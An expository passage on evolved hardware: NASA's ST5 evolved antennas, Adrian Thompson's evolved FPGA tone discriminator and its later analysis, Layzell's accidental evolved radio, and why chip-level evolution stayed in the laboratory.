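Each candidate was a tree of commands, much like Koza's programs. One command, "forward", added a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness. Three others turned the direction of the next piece about the x, y or z axis. If two commands followed a "forward", the arm split into two wires at the end of that piece. Construction started at the tip of a 0.4 cm feed wire. When the arm was complete, the program added three copies, rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

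The population had 200 members. NEC4, a program that simulates the electromagnetic behaviour of wires, supplied the measurements for the fitness function, in which lower scores are better:

F = V × G × N

V is the product of the adjusted standing wave ratios at the two frequencies. At the receiving frequency, a ratio s above 1.25 counts as s + 2(s − 1.25), and anything below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so there is no reward for going lower. The transmitting frequency has the same rule with 1.15 in place of 1.25. For G and N, the program checks the gain in 792 directions, spaced every 5 degrees from 40 to 90 degrees off the axis and all the way around it. G is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 decibels across these directions. N is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction where the gain is below about 0 decibels.

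Suppose an antenna has ratios of 1.4 when receiving and 1.1 when transmitting, and a gain of −0.5 decibels in ten directions but ample gain in all the others. The 1.4 counts as 1.7, so V = 1.7 × 1.1 = 1.87. The gain is 1 decibel too low in each of the ten directions, so G = 2, and N is also 2. The score is about 7.5, compared with 1.21 for an antenna that meets every target.

The team set the target at 0.5 instead of 0 decibels to allow for errors in the simulation. To allow for imperfect manufacturing, the program simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept only the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

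The team also ran a simpler algorithm, which didn't allow branches and described each arm by the coordinates of its bends. They built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branched one, ST5-3-10, met the gain requirement in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, but its standing wave ratios were slightly too high, which the team blamed on a mismatch with the test equipment. Its evolved tree of instructions was far more complicated than the wire it described, with runs of up to a dozen turning commands where two would have done.

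Lohn and colleagues estimated that the first prototype took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. That probably understates the work behind the evolved antenna a little, since it leaves out the years that Linden and others had already spent on the method. The two teams also had slightly different aims. The contractor concentrated on a further "desired" specification for high gain near 90 degrees, and the helix didn't strictly meet the basic requirement that the evolved antenna satisfied. The evolved antenna's designers have ranked the two differently in different papers. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) call their performance comparable, while in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) write that the evolved antennas outperformed the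 helix.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the antenna ST5-3-10 was going through its flight tests, the mission changed launch vehicles, which put the satellites in a much lower orbit. According to a 2006 NASA paper by Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40 degrees of its axis.

An antenna with four identical arms could not send a signal straight out along its axis. Each arm has a partner on the opposite side, carrying the same current in the opposite sideways direction, so the signals from the two cancel along the axis. Current flowing along the axis sends nothing in that direction either. The team therefore switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches because they had found it hard to build branched antennas precisely enough.

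Most of the other changes were to the fitness function. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so the gain needed to stay nearly constant around the axis, and the team replaced N with a measure of how much the gain varied. They also rewrote G so that shortfalls between 40 and 80 degrees counted about ten times as much as those nearer the axis. In these directions the penalty was how far the gain fell below a target of 2 decibels, and it rose three times as fast once the gain dropped below 0. Before weighting, the penalty was 1 point for a gain of 1 decibel and 5 points for a gain of −1.

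In less than a month the team had a new design, ST5-33-142-7, and a prototype. The first antenna had taken about three months, including setting up the algorithms. Computing the design took only about ten hours of that, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews. In the release, NASA compares the antennas to bent paperclips.

Linden and colleagues also compared pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Two helices had an efficiency of 38%, one helix with one evolved antenna had 80%, and two evolved antennas had 93%. The efficiencies differed mainly because the evolved antennas kept a high gain over a wider range of angles. The evolved antennas also had fewer parts because they didn't need the helix's phasing circuit.

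NASA launched the satellites on March 22, 2006, each carrying one evolved antenna and one helix. The evolved antennas were the first computer-evolved hardware in space, and they worked until the mission ended that June. Victor Sank, who ran communications for ST5, said that with earlier knowledge of the method "we would have specified evolved antennas for all six" positions. The quotation comes from Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space*, an announcement from the company where Linden was chief scientist, but the measured efficiencies also favor the evolved antennas.

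### Small problems and good simulators

A sceptic could say that these successes came from small problems with reliable simulators that needed little computing power. The evolved filter had 14 main parts, and the antenna was a single bent wire, while Intel's 80486 processor already had more than a million transistors.

These problems were small but still hard for people. Professional engineers spent five person-months on the ST5 helix, and their antenna fell short of the basic gain requirement. A bent wire is hard to design because moving one bend changes the signal in every direction at once, so an engineer can't divide the work into modules.

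The simulator's reliability mattered a great deal, and Koza lists good simulators among the conditions that suit genetic programming. NEC4 was accurate enough. Linden said that evolved antennas, though they looked haphazard, had nearly always worked as predicted the first time anyone built them. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate, so during evolution the team replaced it with an infinite flat metal surface, then checked the best designs on a realistic surface.

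In most of the projects on Koza's list, simulation used more computer time than the evolutionary algorithm did. The runs that matched the six recent circuit patents each took 80 hours on 1,000 computers. Linden and colleagues later evolved an antenna for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite, in three stages that allowed up to 25 million simulations. A single processor would need about 290 days to run that many at one second each, or about 2,800 years at an hour each.

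The need to test designs limits evolution more than logic synthesis. Synthesis software rewrites a formula in steps that preserve its meaning, so it doesn't have to simulate the circuit after every change. An evolutionary algorithm's changes can alter what the circuit does, so the algorithm has to test every candidate from scratch.

Simulated evolution has to test each candidate design under enough conditions. *A VHDL Core for Intrinsic Evolution of Discrete Time Filters* describes a digital filter that Gwaltney and Dutton evolved on an FPGA at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, using a signal made of tones at 100 and 500 Hz. The filter also worked on a mixture of five tones in that range, but it produced large errors on a signal that swept up to 1,200 Hz. Each further condition a commercial circuit must handle, such as another temperature or supply voltage, requires another simulation.

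Terry and colleagues suggest that evolved circuits might never reach real use, possibly because SPICE is slow and must be run again for so many conditions. They scored their own candidates on a reconfigurable analog chip, which is faster than SPICE, but recognized that the resulting circuits might not be useful more generally.

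## What did Thompson's evolved circuit do, and how far was it explained?

Scoring candidates on a real chip avoids the slow simulator and lets a circuit use physical effects that the simulator leaves out. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted to see what would happen if nothing discouraged such effects. He evolved a circuit on an FPGA that could tell a low tone from a high one. It became famous as a circuit that nobody understood, but by 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained most of how it worked.

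### A hundred cells and no clock

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a 64 by 64 grid of cells. The genetic algorithm configured only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and he held the other cells at constant values. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and contains a function unit, which can compute any logic function of two inputs and some functions of three. A cell can send each neighbour either the output of its function unit or a signal arriving from one of its other sides, so it can pass signals along while computing something else.

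Each cell's settings took up 18 bits. Eight of them chose what the cell sent to its four neighbours, with two bits per neighbour to select one of four options, and the other ten set its inputs and its function. The whole corner took 1,800 bits, which allows 2^1800 configurations, or about 10^542. The algorithm could try any of them without damaging the chip, because the chip's internal wires carry signals in only one direction and no setting can join two outputs.

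The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson chose the task as a first step towards recognizing patterns in signals, and noted that such a circuit could also decode data sent over a telephone line as changes in frequency.

A circuit with a clock can easily tell the two tones apart by counting the ticks between one rise of the input and the next, since the slower tone gives ten times as many. A circuit could also use a resistor and capacitor, which take a known time to charge. Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes on a signal in under 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds, while a 10 kHz wave stays high for 50,000 nanoseconds at a time and a 1 kHz wave for 500,000.

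Cells connected in a ring can act as a clock, but Thompson thought that this would take far more than 100 cells, according to Davidson (1997) in the New Scientist article *Creatures from primordial silicon*. Many people told Thompson that the task was impossible.

### Two weeks of breeding

The population began as 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To make each new generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The best string therefore had twice as many offspring on average as the middle one, however small its lead. The algorithm recombined parents 70% of the time, cutting both at the same random point. Each bit then had a 0.15% chance of flipping, so strings had 2.7 flips on average and about 7% of them (e^−2.7) had none.

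To test a string, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and had a tone generator play ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, took one reading of the output for each burst. If I₁ is the sum of the five readings at 1 kHz, and I₁₀ is the sum at 10 kHz, the score is

fitness = c · |k₁·I₁ − k₂·I₁₀|

where c is a constant that has no effect on the ranking. A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the two tones. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gives the high output.

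Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ to 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, a difference of only 0.7%. He chose these values by experiment so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. With equal constants, slight differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave plain wires a small score, and the population got stuck on them. In earlier attempts, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates 1 from 0. Those runs failed, presumably because a slight improvement in the voltage did not raise the score.

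Thompson ran 5,000 generations of 50 strings, or about 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, the tests come to two weeks, and he worked on another project while the computer ran them.

### From a constant voltage to a clean answer

Thompson kept an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws a voltage as it changes over time, connected to the output. It showed the following for the best circuit of each generation:

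| Generation | Output during 1 kHz tone | Output during 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts | Constant 5 volts |
| 220 | Copy of the input | Copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly high | Copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with odd waveforms | Mostly low, with odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
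| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes | High, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Low | High |

The circuit's neat response to the 1 kHz tone at generation 1,100 was gone by generation 1,400, probably because of the scoring formula. A copied square wave is high half the time, so it averages 2.5 volts. A circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and copies the other therefore gets only half the possible difference in average voltage. A messier circuit that averages 4.5 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other scores better. By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped tones, which the formula allows.

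At generation 220 the copied wave already had a blurred top, with the output wobbling just below 5 volts, faster than the chip's cells can switch between 0 and 1. By generation 2,550 the waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd" to a digital designer, in Thompson's words. A logic gate is a strong amplifier made of a few transistors, and it usually pushes its output to the top or bottom of its voltage range. When gates feed back into one another with no clock, their voltages can stay in between, and nothing in the genetic algorithm prevented this.

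The 50 strings had become nearly identical before the scores began to rise. From then on, the run was changing one family of similar strings, mostly by mutation, rather than combining good pieces from many different random circuits, as people usually picture a genetic algorithm doing. Many of the mutations probably had no effect that the test could measure, but they may have helped by gradually changing the strings until a useful mutation was possible.

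*On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular retelling published by Damn Interesting, reports a success rate of over 50% for the circuit of generation 1,400, but Thompson's score was a difference between average voltages and didn't count right and wrong answers. After generation 4,100 he saw no further change in the best circuit, and when he switched between tones its output changed cleanly with no visible delay. According to Davidson, it was fairly easy to continue the run until a circuit could distinguish the spoken words "go" and "stop".

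### Which cells mattered

The finished circuit has many feedback loops, in which a cell's output eventually returns to its own input. To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first set aside every cell with no path of wires to the output, which left about half. He then looked for cells that he could clamp (hold at a constant 0 or 1) without harming the result. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and ran a longer test than those used during evolution. If the score held up, the program left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

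Clamping some of the cells in the top left corner affected the circuit too little for the program to detect, but the effect became noticeable once the program had clamped them all. Thompson checked those cells himself, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

The working circuit had 32 cells. A few had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Clamping one in the top left corner had a small effect, either adding stray pulses or slightly delaying the response to a new tone. Clamping one at the bottom right severely degraded performance, although no neighbour used the output of its function unit. Two working signals passed through that cell on their way to other cells. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing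 current in one wire disturbs another wire nearby.

Later accounts muddled these numbers. Davidson describes 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output, and reports that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting gives a total of 37, probably by adding Davidson's two figures, and also says the circuit failed if any one of the five was disabled. Thompson himself counted 32 cells in total and reported severe damage from clamping only one of the unconnected cells. Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine article based on a visit to the laboratory, correctly counts the unconnected cells among the 32.

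### Temperature and location

Taubes also reports that Thompson's circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, the tone circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. That is closer to what Thompson measured, but it suggests a more sudden failure.

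Thompson tested the circuit at frequencies from 0.6 to 31 kHz, with the chip's case at 31.2 °C. Above 4.5 kHz the output stayed at 5 volts, and below 1.6 kHz it stayed at 0. In between, it pulsed, spending more time low as the frequency fell. The tones used in the evolutionary run were 1.04 and 10.4 kHz, both some distance outside the range where the output pulsed.

Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. For a small fraction of the time, the output dropped to 0 volts during the high tone when the chip was hot, and rose to 5 volts during the low tone when it was cold. The temperature change had shifted the frequencies at which the output changed, so that one of the two tones fell in the zone where it pulsed. The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, the same range the chip had been exposed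 to during the run.

The circuit also depended less on its location on the chip than many retellings suggest. Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previous best string lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, about seven hours of testing, the population had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this population back to the original corner, the new best string lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

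The finished circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Adapting it to new silicon was about forty times faster than evolving it from scratch, which had taken about 4,100 generations, but a manufacturer would still have to adapt it to every region of every chip.

### The 1999 analysis

In 1997 Thompson guessed that the loops made delayed copies of the input that interfered with the original. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," he told Davidson. The circuit was hard to examine because chips give only digital access to their internal signals.

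Thompson and Layzell published their analysis two years later, out of curiosity but also for a practical reason. Some quite simple systems with feedback run normally for a month and then malfunction, which a test of a few seconds can't reveal, and they wanted to know whether this circuit could do the same.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain feedback loops that pass through gates such as AND and OR. A 0 on one input of an AND gate fixes its output at 0, which breaks any loop through that gate. Whenever the circuit's input is high, a chain of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these parts reach fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low. Part C, which supplies the circuit's output, is a loop around a multiplexer. The multiplexer's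 output returns to its input after about 9 nanoseconds without being inverted, so the loop tends to hold its current value.

They next found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, so they tried single pulses. After one short pulse the output went high, and it stayed high after further short pulses. One long pulse sent it low. The output settled on the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The time between pulses made no difference as long as it was at least 200 nanoseconds.

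The circuit therefore measures how long its input stays high, and responds to frequency only because a faster square wave has shorter pulses. Thompson's earlier frequency sweep suggests that at 31.2 °C the circuit treats pulses under about 110 microseconds (millionths of a second) as short and pulses over about 310 microseconds as long. A 1 kHz wave made of brief pulses with long gaps would presumably register as the high tone.

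During a 10 kHz tone, each pulse lasts 50,000 nanoseconds, but the gates all stop changing after about 20 nanoseconds. They settle to the same values whether the pulse will be long or short. Nothing in the circuit appears to be counting or circulating, yet the output depends on how long the pulse lasted.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. This type of chip uses power mainly when its voltages change, and its power consumption fell to the resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin where they could measure them. Sometimes this upset the circuit or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity during a pulse. In case very brief glitches were circulating unseen, they built a glitch detector out of two spare cells, and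 it found none in any loop.

They also simulated the circuit with PSPICE, a commercial descendant of SPICE, trying many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit never told the tones apart, although it settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying how the FPGA makes its gates and roughly matching the delays, but that version failed too. The circuit's ability to measure time therefore depends on something in the FPGA that neither the logic diagram nor the rebuilt version contains.

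### What they found in the ancestors

Unlike most engineers studying a finished product, Thompson and Layzell could also examine the circuit's ancestors. They traced the run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then kept oscillating at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate parent always oscillated at the slower speed.

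The parent and child had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. These changes do not affect the logic, so the new ability must have come from their physical effect on the chip.

Part A of the finished circuit behaves similarly. When a pulse ends, the loops in part A can change state again and start to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on how long the pulse lasted. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well and could reproduce it in simulation once they supplied the difference in the starting state.

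The simulation also accounts for the unconnected cells. The conversion from oscillation to steady output depends on the precise time signals take to travel from A to B and C, and all the unconnected cells lie on or next to the signals' paths. Changing the simulated delays had much the same effect as clamping the cells, which finely adjust the timing of their neighbours. Eight years after the analysis, Damn Interesting still said the cells most likely worked through "magnetic flux", but the analysis doesn't single out magnetic fields, and the way the cells alter the delays may be more mundane.

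Thompson and Layzell could not explain why part A starts in a different state after a long pulse than after a short one. Their experiments ruled out most of the candidate causes, including circulating glitches, heat from the circuit's own activity, and metastability, in which a gate's output stays between 0 and 1 for a while. They guessed that some stray capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

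The temperature tests are consistent with the guess. Charge generally leaks faster in warmer silicon, so a warm chip should take less time to reach the state that marks a long pulse. At 43.0 °C, the circuit sometimes treated the 48-microsecond pulses of the high tone as long ones. But this is weak evidence, because heat also changes the speed of the gates.

They were more confident about long-term reliability. Each time the input goes high, which is a thousand times a second even with the slower tone, it forces the circuitry into a fixed logical state. Errors have little chance to build up, so a sudden failure after weeks of normal running is very unlikely. This argument applies only to the circuit's own feedback. The unidentified timing effect could still change as the chip ages, and the temperature tests show that outside conditions do shift it.

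### The case for dropping design rules

Thompson meant the experiment to support a general argument. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Nobody can do this, so engineers use modules and simplified models and accept the limits that come with them. Thompson told Taubes that he instead allows evolution "to write all the design rules". An algorithm that scores the behaviour of real hardware doesn't need a model, so it doesn't need these limits either.

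He pointed out that others had already got a lot out of a few parts by letting them interact freely. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter did it in 1949 with small robot "tortoises". Carver Mead, whose textbook with Lynn Conway taught a generation to design chips by simple rules, later built analog chips that relied on the natural behaviour of their transistors.

Thompson's experiment shows that an algorithm can reach a working circuit that engineers would be very unlikely to design. The result doesn't seem to be a one-off, since *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a tone discriminator evolved on a newer chip. Thompson and colleagues also suggest that better circuits may lie outside conventional design, but the experiment gives this claim less support.

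The evidence that the circuit was "better" is mostly its cell count. Taubes reports Thompson's estimate that a human design would need 10 to 100 times as many cells, or a clock, but neither Taubes nor Davidson describes anyone trying to build such a design. Thompson was more careful in the 1996 paper, where he claimed only that his circuit used significantly less silicon and admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

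Design rules could also get in the way of evolution. A modular, clocked circuit is planned from the top down, and most small random changes would break it. A tangle of loops may improve more easily by small steps. But rules would shrink a space of 10^542 configurations to one where engineers already know that solutions exist and have the tools to check them.

Without rules, the search can also settle on effects that nobody intended it to use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Layzell and another researcher, Bird, later tried to evolve an oscillator and got a radio receiver instead. In the tone circuit, the effect was a slow, temperature-dependent change somewhere in the silicon. A clock gives every gate time to settle, whether the chip is warm or cold. Davidson puts the usual working range of a microprocessor at −20 to 80 °C, ten times as wide as that of Thompson's circuit.

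## Why did circuits evolved on real chips stay in the laboratory?

When a genetic algorithm scores circuits on real hardware, each score reflects the design, the chip and the surroundings together. A circuit can evolve to rely on anything that stays the same in every test, such as a quirk of the silicon or a machine on the next bench, and engineers can't tell which from the score. This is why Thompson's tone circuit depended on its chip and its temperature. Design rules that prevent such dependence also exclude the unusual circuits that made the method attractive.

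### The evolved radio

FPGAs are awkward for studying this problem because their internal signals are hard to reach. Thompson's colleague Layzell therefore built his own test board. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes it as a grid of electronic switches. Researchers could plug transistors or other parts into it, and a computer could connect them in any combination.

In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe how Layzell used ten transistors on this board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating wave, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell provided none.

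Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to select. Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was noise:

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, and f is its average frequency over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those samples, and a steadier frequency scores better. If k makes a perfect frequency worth 3 points, a signal that averages 20 kHz and varies between 18 and 22 kHz earns about 2. Only a counted below 60 Hz, because Layzell didn't want circuits to score by picking up 50 Hz mains hum.

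Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the signal had stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. Layzell had foreseen interference from the mains but not from the computers.

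*AI Finds A Way* presents the radio as the outcome of the experiment and leaves out the ten successful runs. But the oscillators from those runs were not very practical either. Replacing the transistors with others of the same model changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading these circuits restored them, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits needed some electric charge that only this order left behind.

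In an earlier experiment, a circuit had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to it, because the instrument gave current a path to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms. Layzell confirmed this by simulating the circuit in SPICE, where it worked once he added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. He could not explain the oscillators in the same way. His simulation did not oscillate even when it included all the stray capacitance he expected on the board.

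### Testing on several chips

Thompson responded by varying the conditions that a circuit should not depend on. According to Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, he listed temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then took the final population from the tone experiment and continued evolving it on five FPGAs held at the limits of these conditions. He found a degree of robustness in four of the five cases.

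A circuit that works on both a cold chip and a hot one will probably work on a warm one, because most physical effects change smoothly. But in arithmetic, a correct answer for one pair of numbers is little evidence that the circuit will get another pair right. Gordon and Bentley describe an experiment in which Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit to multiply two three-bit numbers, scoring candidates on only some of the 64 possible pairs. This never produced a circuit that could multiply in general, even when the researchers drew a new sample of pairs for each generation.

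Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried another approach, which it called mixtrinsic evolution. In each generation, the computer scored some circuits on a chip and others in a simulator, so a family of designs had to work in both to survive. This discourages circuits that rely on one chip's peculiarities or on errors in the simulator. Stoica's group also suggested rewarding circuits that behaved differently on the chip and in the simulator, to discover physical effects that the simulator left out.

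*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, a 2020 paper by Garvie, Flascher, Thompson and colleagues, describes circuits evolved on a chip with a 16 by 16 array of adjustable transistors. Some steered a small wheeled robot towards a target using a deliberately poor camera. To save time, the researchers connected the real chip to a simulated robot during evolution, and the finished controllers then worked on the physical robot. They also evolved controllers that worked in several areas of the array, although areas of one chip probably differ less than separate chips do.

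### Trying again on a modern chip

Experiments like Thompson's nearly stopped after Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 series, which included his chip. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit in that series did, but manufacturers kept the formats of later FPGAs secret. In 2015 Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser presented a full description of the format used by the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA, after reverse-engineering it. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that description to restart the experiments.

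The researchers evolved the configuration of 96 of the chip's logic blocks. Together the blocks have about 83,000 configuration bits, 864 each, so the researchers restricted the search. A block could take signals from at most two of its eight neighbours and compute one logic function. The circuits had no clock. Most random circuits scored zero because no signal reached the output pin. The computer therefore tried random circuits until one scored above zero, usually within a few dozen attempts, and bred the initial population from it.

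The main task was to evolve an oscillator with a set frequency. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the wanted frequency and n was the number of pulses the circuit produced in one second. After 70 generations the best circuit had a quarter of the maximum score, and five generations later it had the maximum. This was an improvement of only 3 Hz, because a circuit that misses by 4 Hz scores 0.25 and one that misses by 1 Hz scores 1. After 100 generations, the best circuit's frequency still varied by as much as 100 Hz, so its top score may partly reflect chance during a one-second measurement.

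Whitley and colleagues then loaded the finished oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. After being refrigerated to 7 °C, the chip produced nothing for several minutes, until it had nearly warmed up again.

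This was only one evolved circuit, but the chips themselves differed. The group also built an oscillator by hand, connecting all 96 blocks in sequence, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. An engineer can allow for that variation, but an evolved circuit may need the exact delays of the chip it evolved on.

Each candidate took about 3.5 seconds to load, which Whitley and colleagues call their most limiting obstacle. They couldn't split the work among several chips because the same bits might score differently on each. In 2022, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported a replication of Thompson's tone experiment that mapped the structure of his chip onto an iCE40 and achieved over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches.

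Loading 250,000 candidates, the number in Thompson's run, takes ten days at 3.5 seconds each. A 130-fold speedup reduces this to under two hours, but Thompson's five-second tests would still take two weeks. Shorter tests would help, but they make it easier for a bad circuit to pass, as the radios did with a two-millisecond sample.

### Why the field declined

In 2012 the journalist Peter Clarke, who remembered being excited by Thompson's work in the 1990s, asked in an EE Times headline what had become of the field. Whitley and colleagues blame the loss of the XC6200 chip and the secrecy that followed, which they attribute to cost and security.

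This explains why FPGA experiments stopped when they did, but probably not why no products followed. Researchers had other hardware, including Layzell's board and several arrays of adjustable transistors. An open format has also been available again since 2015, and the experiments of 2021 and 2022 mostly repeated tasks from the 1990s.

Evolved circuits also stayed small, even in simulation, where the XC6200 didn't matter. In *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Vasicek writes that the field reached a critical stage around 2010, when the outlook for evolving digital circuits was very pessimistic. Larger circuits take longer strings of bits to describe, which makes the search harder, and they need more tests. A multiplier for two n-bit numbers has 4^n possible pairs of inputs, or 64 for three bits, 65,536 for eight bits and about 1.8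 × 10^19 for 32 bits.

Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory tried to evolve larger circuits from bigger building blocks, such as whole arithmetic functions. Thompson objected that bigger blocks make each mutation a bigger change, which could reduce the search to random guessing. The algorithm also can't find anything unusual inside the blocks.

A lack of theory made all of this harder. Nobody could calculate in advance how many blocks a task would need or whether a fitness function would lead to a working circuit, so researchers had to run the experiment to find out. Engineers also had less reason to trust the results. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says that engineers trust computers to calculate and test, while evolutionary designers have to trust them with the whole design process.

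Manufacturers' need for identical parts seems the most serious obstacle, because faster tests and open formats don't remove it. Whitley and colleagues give it as the reason circuits are evolved more often in simulation than on chips. Thompson's population took seven hours to adapt to new silicon. At that rate, adapting a circuit to 1,000 chips would occupy one test bench for nearly ten months, and someone would then have to check each chip's slightly different circuit. Evolving one robust design for every chip avoids this work but gives up the peculiarities of individual chips, a main attraction of evolving on real hardware.

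### Adjusting and repairing chips

Evolution on real hardware did find a use in correcting for differences between chips. In radio chips for mobile phones, small manufacturing variations shift the frequencies that a filter lets through. Engineers can design the filter in the usual way, include some adjustable amplifiers, and have a genetic algorithm tune them on each finished chip. Gordon and Bentley report in *Evolving Hardware* that filters tuned this way were already in commercial products. The tuning allowed smaller components that used less power.

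A similar method corrects the timing of digital chips. Suppose the clock ticks every 10 units of time, and a signal takes 11 units to get from register A to register B but only 9 from B to register C. The chip fails because the first signal reaches B too late. If B receives its clock tick 1 unit late, the first signal has 11 units to arrive and the second has 9, so both arrive on time. Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues added adjustable delays to the registers of a circuit for testing memory and used a genetic algorithm to set them after manufacture. In simulation, this increased the share of usable chips by almost 50%.

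In both cases, an engineer has designed the circuit and knows what each adjustable value does. The algorithm only chooses the values, and the factory can check the result against an ordinary specification.

Repairing faults is harder. In one experiment that Gordon and Bentley describe, Vigander damaged a four-bit multiplier at random and evolved repairs. The repaired circuits recovered most of their function, but full recovery required several of them to vote on each answer. NASA was strongly interested in such repairs because nobody can replace a chip on a distant spacecraft. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a plan for electronics that would redesign themselves during missions at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) reports laboratory work towards that goal.

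Greenwood objects in *On the Practicality of Using Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* that earlier research had mostly ignored deadlines. A spacecraft can't tolerate a faulty controller indefinitely, and evolution on the chip takes an unpredictable amount of time. Layzell had pointed out that a system in continuous use can't stop to try out new designs. Stoica's group accepted that evolution should not run critical spacecraft controls until someone could validate the results, and concentrated on sensors.

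An evolutionary algorithm has to search again for every circuit it repairs. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) describes a neural network trained in advance to change a damaged circuit's gates until the circuit works again, so most of the computing happens only once. The network repaired over 99.99% of the damage from soft errors, in which stored bits flip, even when the damage was up to five times larger than in its training examples. It also worked on circuits 1.7 times as wide as those it had trained on.

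### Evolution in other materials

A search that can use the physics of a chip could also use the physics of something that nobody designed as a circuit. Bird and Layzell trace this idea to the British cybernetician Gordon Pask. In 1958 he passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution. Threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current and dissolved elsewhere. He rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although Pask had not specified how.

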